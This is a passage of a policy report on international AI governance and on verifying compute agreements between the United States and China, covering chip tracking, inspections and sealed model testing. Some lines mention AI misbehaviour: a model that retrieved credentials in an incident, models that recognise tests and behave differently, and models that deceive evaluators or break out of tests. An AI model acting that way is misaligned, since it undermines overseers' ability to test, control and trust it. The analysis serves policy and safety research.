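OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to validating and investigating the facts. The code allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report. A company records what it does not yet know, updates the report at least every four weeks and files a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Medicare case supports that approach, because the extra weeks did not make OpenAI's first account accurate. OpenAI said in its September email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but later said that the model had retrieved some.

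The Australian government was slow as well. OpenAI had emailed a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. They saw the email almost 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the country's cyber intelligence agency that afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September. A named office with staff on duty could have saved several days, and the US–China channel still needs one.

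The EU and Californian reporting deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so they would not have shortened the longest part of the delay, the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff urgently. If so, better monitoring would have saved more time than any deadline in the table.

### Catastrophic risk or unequal access

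CERRE finds the same broad aims in every jurisdiction it studied, including preventing harm, promoting innovation and protecting national security. The jurisdictions prioritize these aims differently. Such differences underlie most disputes about scope, including whether international bodies should concentrate on catastrophes or on unequal access to AI.

The consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue of July 2026 provides the best evidence about priorities. Governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

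The ranking is weaker evidence of a conflict than it appears. The OECD's submission (2026) reproduces the question, which asked respondents to choose up to four themes from a list, so a government could choose both capacity-building and safety. If the ranking comes from those answers, it shows how often each group chose a theme, not which theme respondents would give up. The safety option, "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was also so broad that it could cover anything from a faulty medical chatbot to an engineered pandemic.

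Individual submissions show that supporters of "safety" can disagree widely. The Global South Alliance, in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asks for agreed "red lines" around uses of AI that endanger human rights, democracy or social well-being. Bryson (2026), in *Full response to the April 2026 UN Consultation*, wants legal liability for AI products and "no nonsense" about AI itself being an existential threat. Neither position is close to that of a government worried mainly about escaped AI agents.

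Poorer countries have an interest in a broad agenda because it may bring them money, training and computing power. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum asks states to adopt "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle from environmental law, every state shares a duty, but those that contributed more to a problem or can better afford to solve it do more. Applied to AI, it would probably put most of the cost on the United States, China and other rich countries. Those countries gain from a narrower agenda because it costs them less and concentrates on subjects where they already have experts.

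Each side also has a good argument. A country without people who can assess AI models cannot judge what it is buying or prepare its hospitals for AI-assisted hacking, and its citizens are missing the benefits of AI now. But a pandemic engineered with the help of an AI model would spread to countries that had no part in building the model, and those with weak health systems might suffer most. The Paris and New Delhi summits also showed that a broad agenda can leave little time to discuss severe risks.

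Training more people to evaluate models would serve both aims. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the UN co-chairs' summary supports building "capacity, not access alone". The two aims are harder to reconcile when poorer countries ask for advanced chips or unrestricted models, because these can increase both access and danger.

### Military use

Military AI is outside the scope of the UN panel and the EU's AI Act, although a bank and an army can use the same general-purpose model. Governments have an interest in keeping it out. The United States and China each want military advantages from AI, and neither wants to reveal how it uses the technology. EU members want to keep control of national security, and the UAE has recently been at war.

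The argument for excluding military uses is that governments would otherwise refuse to discuss anything. An expert panel that asked about weapons might lose the cooperation of the governments it most needs. Governments can also discuss autonomous weapons in separate disarmament talks, with officials who know the subject.

The argument for including military AI is that some of the worst accidents would be military. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an adversary does. He expects deadly mistakes to continue until a catastrophe forces governments to reconsider. He also admits that researchers lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could usefully begin by writing such scenarios, since they would not have to describe real weapons.

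### Political content

China's registration tests treat subversive speech as a safety risk. The Communist Party has a clear interest in this, because a chatbot that criticised its rule could reach millions of people. The Chinese government can also argue that AI makes persuasion easy enough to disturb public order and that each country should decide what content its own public services may produce.

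The United States objects that such rules turn safety into censorship. Vance argued this in Paris when he refused to work with authoritarian governments on AI. If an international safety standard included political content, a developer might have to suppress lawful criticism in one country to satisfy the government of another. The objection is strong, although the Trump administration also has views about what models should say, and in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order does not restrict what companies offer to the public.

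Britain told its AI Security Institute not to work on freedom of speech. The EU code covers "harmful manipulation" to prevent large-scale harm, not to protect a ruling party. The UAE and Saudi Arabia punish some political speech online, so their governments may object less to China's position than the US government does.

GCSP includes large-scale manipulation among the risks "nobody disputes", but governments could mean opposite things by this phrase. One might mean a foreign campaign to mislead voters, while another might mean a domestic campaign to inform them. An agreement could avoid this problem by covering only hacking, weapons and loss of control, but it would then leave out some real harm, such as the fraudulent campaigns that AI can help people run on a huge scale.

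### Open-weight models

Several of the commitments are hard to apply to open-weight models. A developer that has published its weights can no longer secure them, and it may never learn of incidents it would have to report. The EU code tries to reduce the reporting problem by requiring signatories to help users, and companies that modify their models, to report incidents, but someone who has removed a model's safeguards to commit a crime will not report it.

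By releasing models openly, Chinese developers win foreign users who might not trust a service run from China. Open models also make the Gulf states less dependent on American services, and Abu Dhabi's own institute publishes the Falcon models. In the United States, companies that sell access to closed models lose business to free ones, but the Trump administration has encouraged open American models so that the rest of the world does not build on Chinese ones.

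The main arguments for open models are that users do not depend on a supplier and that more people can study a model and adapt it to their language. The main argument against them is that the developer cannot recall the copies if researchers later discover a danger.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to models of different capability. Most open-weight models are not dangerous enough to justify restrictions. A reasonable rule would therefore depend on what a model can do, with stricter tests before a developer publishes a very capable one. The AI Act goes some way towards this by excusing providers of open models from some paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

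### Who may set the rules

The United States and China take opposite positions on whether an international body should have authority over AI. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* reports that Michael Kratsios said at the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported, although he said that the technology had "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful".

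The United States has an interest in opposing a global AI regulator, which would restrict it more than any other country because it has the leading developers and most of the computing power. Its argument on the merits is that voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but not an international body. UN bodies also tend to be slow, and they give authoritarian governments a say over technology that people use to speak and to find information. This is the administration's position, and not all Americans share it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

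China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. When the Global Dialogue was launched in September 2025, China argued that every nation needed a seat, or AI governance would become "a game of the club of wealthy nations", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The UN suits China's interests because China has many partners among developing countries, which form the majority there, and is outside the G7 and the network of safety institutes. China also argues that people in every country will live with the consequences of AI, so a few governments should not write the rules alone. Many other countries make the same argument, and its validity doesn't depend on China's interests.

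The American and Chinese positions are closer in practice than in speeches. The United States sent an official to the Dialogue in July 2026, endorsed the New Delhi declaration and agreed to an incident channel with China. It seems willing to cooperate as long as no outside body can give orders to American developers. China has not publicly proposed giving the UN or WAICO the power to stop a Chinese laboratory from releasing a model. Both governments therefore keep the final decision for themselves. They disagree more about where countries should meet and who should take part than about who should control the laboratories.

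The European Union sets rules for its own market without waiting for global agreement, which suits it because it has many customers but few leading developers. It argues that governments have a right to set conditions for products sold to their citizens. American companies reply that one region's rules can shape products everywhere, since building a single version may be cheaper. CERRE recommends that the EU work with middle powers such as Britain, Canada and Japan on a common approach instead of imitating Washington or Beijing.

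Britain prefers to build influence through its testing institute and has little to gain from a confrontation over authority. It can argue that governments should agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities before they write detailed rules, but measuring those capabilities does not stop a developer from releasing the model.

The Gulf states have the most to lose from having to choose between the United States and China, because they all want to keep access to both countries' technology. In 2023 the UAE called for common rules that would not hold back innovation. This is a reasonable aim for a country that imports most of its frontier technology, but it leaves open who would write the rules.

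## Why verification is disputed

A government that agreed to limit frontier AI would want evidence that its rivals were complying too. So far there is little to verify, because the United States and China have agreed only to warn each other about incidents and to keep talking. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements between the two countries to take a long time.

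Researchers disagree about whether the available methods could catch a state determined to cheat. Governments also worry that an inspector who can see enough to catch cheating may see things worth stealing or attacking.

### What would have to be checked

Imagine an agreement under which a developer must test every very large model for its ability to help build biological weapons, and may not release one that fails. A government checking on a rival would need to know four things:

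- how many AI chips the rival holds, and where they are
- which training runs those chips have carried out
- whether the test results are genuine and belong to the model in question
- whether the model in use is the one that passed, with its safeguards still on

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mainly by researchers at the American institute RAND, sorts cheating by what a state has declared. A state can cheat within its declarations by lying about what it trained, or by truthfully declaring something that breaks the rules and hoping nobody notices. It can cheat outside them by running secret work on known machines, or by building a hidden data centre. A sensible cheat would choose whichever of these four routes is least likely to be detected. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching three kinds of cheating and a 20% chance of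 catching the fourth, their chance of catching a cheat would therefore be close to 20%.

Hidden sites are the hardest of the four because a state can easily prove that it has something but can hardly ever prove that it does not, as Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University. A state can open a data centre to visitors, but it has no equivalent way to show that no other data centre exists.

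Both reports focus on chips because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories. The other ingredients of AI are data and algorithms, which anyone can copy onto a portable drive.

### How large a secret training run would be

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations is five times the level at which California's law begins to apply. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's maximum, completes roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a developer would need about 161,000 chips to finish the run in that time. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw about 225 megawatts, three-quarters of what xAI's Colossus needed in March 2025.

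A state would struggle to hide a large data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, largely by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller ones.

If better algorithms triple training efficiency every year, then after two years a developer could reach the same capability with a ninth of the computing, or about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts. A single site of that size would still be visible from space. But the developer could divide the work among three sites of about 8 megawatts each, or run 6,000 chips for nine months instead of 18,000 for three. After a third year of such progress, 6,000 chips would be enough to finish in 90 days.

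Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that the search for hidden sites would reach this point first. Monitoring known sites would keep working for longer, and so would tracking new chips, because one company makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three make the fast memory those processors need. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

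That first search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which used public sources to find sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 18,000 chips in the example are about 0.5% of that last group. Governments could do better than Epoch, which looked only for large facilities and has no intelligence agents, but they would start with many chips unaccounted for.

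Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could prevent a particular capability forever. They want verification to cover only the newest and most powerful models, so that governments can understand and prepare for each new danger before many others can reproduce it. This seems realistic for hacking, since software makers can fix flaws within weeks or months. It is less reassuring for engineered diseases, because vaccines and better hospitals take much longer.

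### What the methods detect and miss

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Contradictions in a state's own figures | Consistent lies and omissions | Usable as soon as states agree |
| Chip location checks | Chips that have left a permitted area | What a chip is computing, and for whom | Simple version possible through a software update; tamper-resistant version needs years |
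| Site inspection | Missing, extra or altered chips at known sites | Undeclared sites | Long nuclear experience; little for AI |
| Network and power monitoring | Large undeclared computations at known sites | Small computations; hidden sites | Needs research and new equipment |
| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities; false test results | Models that nobody shows them | In use within countries, mostly by consent |
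| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any kind of breach, including hidden sites | Plans known only to a few loyal people | Could start quickly; reliability unknown |
| Intelligence | Any kind of breach, without the rival's help | Well-kept secrets | Already in use; hard to prove to others |

### Declarations and location checks

Declarations can help inspectors even though a state can lie in them. Once a state has listed all its large data centres, any unlisted one in its territory is a breach, whatever its machines are doing. Inspectors then only have to find the building, which is much easier than finding out what it is for.

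A chip location check works by timing a reply. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that manufacturers could add this function to advanced chips by updating their firmware, the basic software that controls a chip.

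The check does not reveal what the chip is computing or who is using it from abroad. It also depends on the key staying secret, because a smuggler who extracted it could use a copy in a permitted country to answer the check in place of the chip. A stronger version would put the chip and a secure processor in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that developing this would take one to two years, and that producing it and fitting it to existing chips would take another.

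The technology is still at the simpler stage. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical paper from November, describes timed replies as the state of the art. Nvidia offers customers an optional tool that reports whether a chip is inside its permitted region, and the exporter or regulator has to decide how to respond.

### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers and look for signs of tampering. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, offers a model. Its inspectors examine facilities during construction to make sure nobody adds a hidden room, and it increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors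 could not establish that the chips were doing permitted work. Inspectors would then confirm that the chips stayed off.

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and is breaking the rules at two of them, and inspectors choose 20 at random. The chance that they miss the first offending site is 80/100, and the chance that they then also miss the second is 79/99. They therefore have about a 36% chance of finding at least one breach (1 − 80/100 × 79/99).

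This assumes that inspectors always recognise a breach at an offending site. If they recognise it only half the time, the probability of discovery falls to 19%. Even if they always recognised it, they would have to visit 69 of the 100 sites to reach 90%. On the same assumption, a new random sample of 20 sites each year would give a 74% chance of discovery over three years, provided that the breaches continued.

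Good information helps more than a few extra visits. If a satellite image or an informant narrowed the suspects to 40 sites, and both offenders were among them, the same 20 visits would find at least one offender about 76% of the time. But these figures cover only declared sites. Inspectors could visit all 100, find nothing wrong, and know no more about whether there was a hidden data centre elsewhere.

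A 36% risk of exposure might deter a state with little to gain from cheating, but probably not one that expected a decisive military advantage.

### Watching what the chips do

An inspector who counts chips today cannot tell what they computed last month. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to find out.

The most revealing way to check a state's declarations is for inspectors to compare them with records kept by the chips themselves. Built-in security features could make each chip sign a record of the work it had done. But the state under inspection, or a supplier it controls, may have made the chip. Such features also have a poor security record. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers had found 55 weaknesses in comparable technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Some hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million flawed chips at $30,000 each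 would cost $120 billion.

Another way to verify the work a state has declared is to attach "taps" to the network, which record a random sample of the data passing between chips. Inspectors then check whether the sample matches the declared work. Taps that could capture all the traffic would require changes to equipment that manufacturers now integrate closely with the chips. Encrypted traffic would be useless to inspectors unless the operator shared the key.

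The third way relies on power meters and other simple sensors, which inspectors use to estimate how much computing a site has done in total. They then repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training runs on computers they trust, to check that the results roughly match. If the declared work is genuine but accounts for only 70% of the computing, the operator has to explain the other 30%.

Such measurements are inexact, and small errors matter more as training becomes more efficient. An error of 5% at a site with 161,000 chips could hide the work of about 8,000 chips. In the earlier example, that would be enough for the forbidden training run after three years.

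The two main reports differ on how soon such equipment could be ready. Harack and colleagues think companies could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues emphasise that precise checks might need one device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices, and that some of the analysis still lacks a complete solution. Both could be right, because a simple meter is much easier to make than a complete system that can withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service. The slower estimate is the safer guide for planning an agreement between the United States and China.

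In July 2025, Harack and colleagues also judged how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. They thought states could already verify a project to which several countries contributed resources. They judged that rules on what data centres compute were not yet verifiable but could become so after five years of serious effort, while rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify. A scheme for detecting and responding to computing emergencies was also not yet verifiable, and they said only that it "maybe" would be after five years. The last judgement matters for the US–China incident channel because neither government could easily tell whether the other had kept quiet about an accident.

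### Evaluators, staff and spies

Outside evaluators can find dangerous abilities that power meters cannot detect, because they examine the model itself. Their main weakness is that they can test only the models they receive. A state could give them a harmless version, or a model might recognise the test and behave differently. Embedded evaluators, who follow a model through training, should be harder to fool.

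Rival states would need a way for evaluators to test a model without being able to copy it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, which both sides would build and guard together. While a model is training, the developer's machines would produce short codes that match the exact data, program and model in use. Later the developer would bring the files to the neutral site, where computers would recalculate the codes. If the codes matched, the evaluators would know they had the real model. They would run their tests inside, and only the result would leave the building.

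Some of this technology exists. In a pilot, Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined ran confidential safety tests using security features built into chips. But the participants were cooperating willingly. A test between the United States and China would have to withstand each government's best hackers.

The simplest verification methods rely on people. A government that broke an agreement would have to trust a large group to keep quiet. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta named 529 for Llama 3 and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. These counts leave out many of the staff who build and maintain data centres. An agreement could reward employees who report breaches and let them meet inspectors privately. Inspectors could also question staff about a short list of agreed subjects.

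Whistleblowers and interviews could also expose a hidden site or a tampered meter that technical methods miss. But a state can choose a small, loyal team and threaten anyone who talks. AI may also make hiding easier, since a laboratory that automates its research needs fewer people.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit informants and break into computers without the other state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But a government that accuses a rival may have to keep its best evidence secret to protect the source, and other countries then have to take its word.

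The case for verification rests on using many methods together. For example, a state that puts a data centre underground to hide it from satellites needs builders, any of whom might reveal it. The argument is sensible but comes largely from desk research. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of the verification technologies.

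### Seeing enough, but not too much

Even verification methods that worked perfectly might be unacceptable. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that rival states would both gain from agreeing to spend less on weapons, since their heavy spending often leaves neither safer, but that the need for monitoring makes such agreements rare. Each state has to see enough of the other's forces to be confident that the other is not cheating, but what it sees may also help it to attack.

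An agreement is possible only if each side can verify the other's compliance without seeing more than the other can safely show. If inspectors can't count the missiles at a secret base without learning its layout, and revealing the layout would endanger the state that owns it, no compromise can satisfy both sides, and both may be right to refuse an agreement even if they want one.

Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, the Cold War and Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Harack and colleagues add that Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared they would learn how his security services worked and help foreign powers attack him. Refusing inspection is therefore weak evidence of guilt. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear inspections.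 That rule would discourage obstruction, but it could lead inspectors to falsely accuse a government that refused only because it feared spying.

Inspecting model weights poses a severe security risk because an inspector who copies them has a working model, unlike one who copies a missile's serial number. Sealed testing is meant to solve this by letting a government learn whether a model passed without seeing its weights. The tests are also sensitive, for the same reasons that Washington keeps its hacking tests secret.

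Information about the number and location of a country's chips is less valuable to a rival than the country's models. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, even though each could have used the information to choose targets. But data centres are fragile, and the 2026 strikes on Amazon's facilities in the Gulf have made the danger of revealing their locations easier to imagine. A government might share a national total and allow visits to commercial sites, but be reluctant to hand over a full map.

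**Military data centres** are the hardest case. An inspector could learn which units use AI, how much computing they have and where an enemy should strike. But if an agreement exempted military sites, a state could move a forbidden training run into one. After two years of the efficiency gains in the earlier example, that run would need only 18,000 chips. Harack and colleagues suggest research into data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and seal before the army moved them to a secret place. Monitoring equipment would continue to check what the chips did without revealing where they were. This might work for limits on training, but a rival still could not tell whether an army was using a permitted model to choose targets.

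Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. If he is right, these tools could remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman describe, at least for declared models and chips. They would help less with hidden sites, because inspectors can rule those out only by searching places where the state says there is nothing, which may include the places it most wants to protect.

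Governments have sometimes accepted imperfect checks. In 1988, the American secretary of state George Shultz defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union by telling senators that absolute verification did not exist and that the treaty's layers of checks would be enough. Many states also joined a ban on biological weapons that has no formal verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. Governments would find it harder to take that view of frontier AI if they came to believe that a small lead could decide a war.

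### Where each government stands

China objects to American chips that report their location. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or remote off switches.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require location checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but it had not become law by November. From Beijing's point of view, the checks would be one-sided, because they would show Washington where China's American chips were without giving Beijing any information about chips in the United States. A Chinese official might also fear that a feature for locating chips could later be used to disable them.

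That fear has some technical basis. *5G CATS* proposes hardware that would act against a chip outside its permitted area, not just report it. An ordinary timed reply gives the exporter no such power. The United States has a fair interest in knowing whether buyers have smuggled its chips, but China has good reason to treat these checks as enforcement of American export rules. The checks would look more like arms control if they applied to both countries' chips and neither government could switch off the other's.

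Chinese regulators can inspect a public service's training data and algorithms, but no rule gives an independent evaluator a continuing place inside a laboratory, according to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework now covers models that deceive evaluators or break out of tests, and recommends that developers check safety during training, but it remains guidance. Lee and Hedlin add that several ministries share oversight and that China has no specialised central testing body. A foreign government seeking evidence about a Chinese model might therefore have to deal with more than one ministry.

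**The United States** is more willing to check on other countries than to be inspected itself. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep them out of countries of concern. But the US government keeps its own testing scheme secret from Americans, so it is unlikely to open it to Chinese inspectors or to an international body whose authority it rejects.

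Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing practices. This is a smaller step than verification, because each government could learn how the other tests models without seeing any results. The exchange would help both test better, but it would not show whether either had kept a promise.

The American government would also struggle to vouch for its own companies, because they have no general federal duty to report AI incidents. The Commerce Department's testing centre is short of money, although Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, more than the Associated Press reported.

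The European Union has the clearest legal powers to inspect models, but only those on its market. A developer that kept a model for its own use in Texas or Shenzhen would probably be outside their reach. EU inspections could show whether a particular commercial model met European rules, but not whether China and the United States were keeping an agreement with each other.

The United Kingdom's institute tests models only with the developer's consent, so it would have no right to continue if relations with a company broke down.

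The Gulf states have accepted American security terms for their largest data centres. Those terms are a form of verification, but they do not limit what an approved American company may train there.

Any wider agreement would still need the Gulf states to take part, because a country that hosts many chips could rent them to anyone trying to avoid the rules. A Gulf government might offer a site for the neutral data centre. China would have reason to object if the site were full of American chips under American supervision, but both sides might accept a separate building with jointly chosen equipment.

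### Research that rivals could share

Even without a treaty, rivals can work on the tools that a treaty would require. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four research areas: verification, shared safety protocols, infrastructure and model evaluation. For each, it considers whether cooperation could speed up dangerous capabilities, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets or create an opportunity to do harm.

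The paper finds verification methods and shared protocols the most suitable areas for international cooperation. Both mostly involve procedures and equipment, so researchers can discuss them without revealing how their country's best models work. Testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is riskier, because a good test needs questions written by people who know how such weapons work, and a rival could learn from the questions.

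Joint research on verification also helps because neither government is likely to let equipment designed only by the other into its data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides can inspect and perhaps develop together. Sensors do not need the most advanced chips, and Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly produce the sensors in older factories, where the processes are less secret.

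American and Chinese engineers could begin with a power meter for a data centre. It would reveal little about either country's models, and each side could build a copy and try to break it. Knowing how the meter works would make its readings easier to falsify, so both governments would want to find its weaknesses before relying on it.
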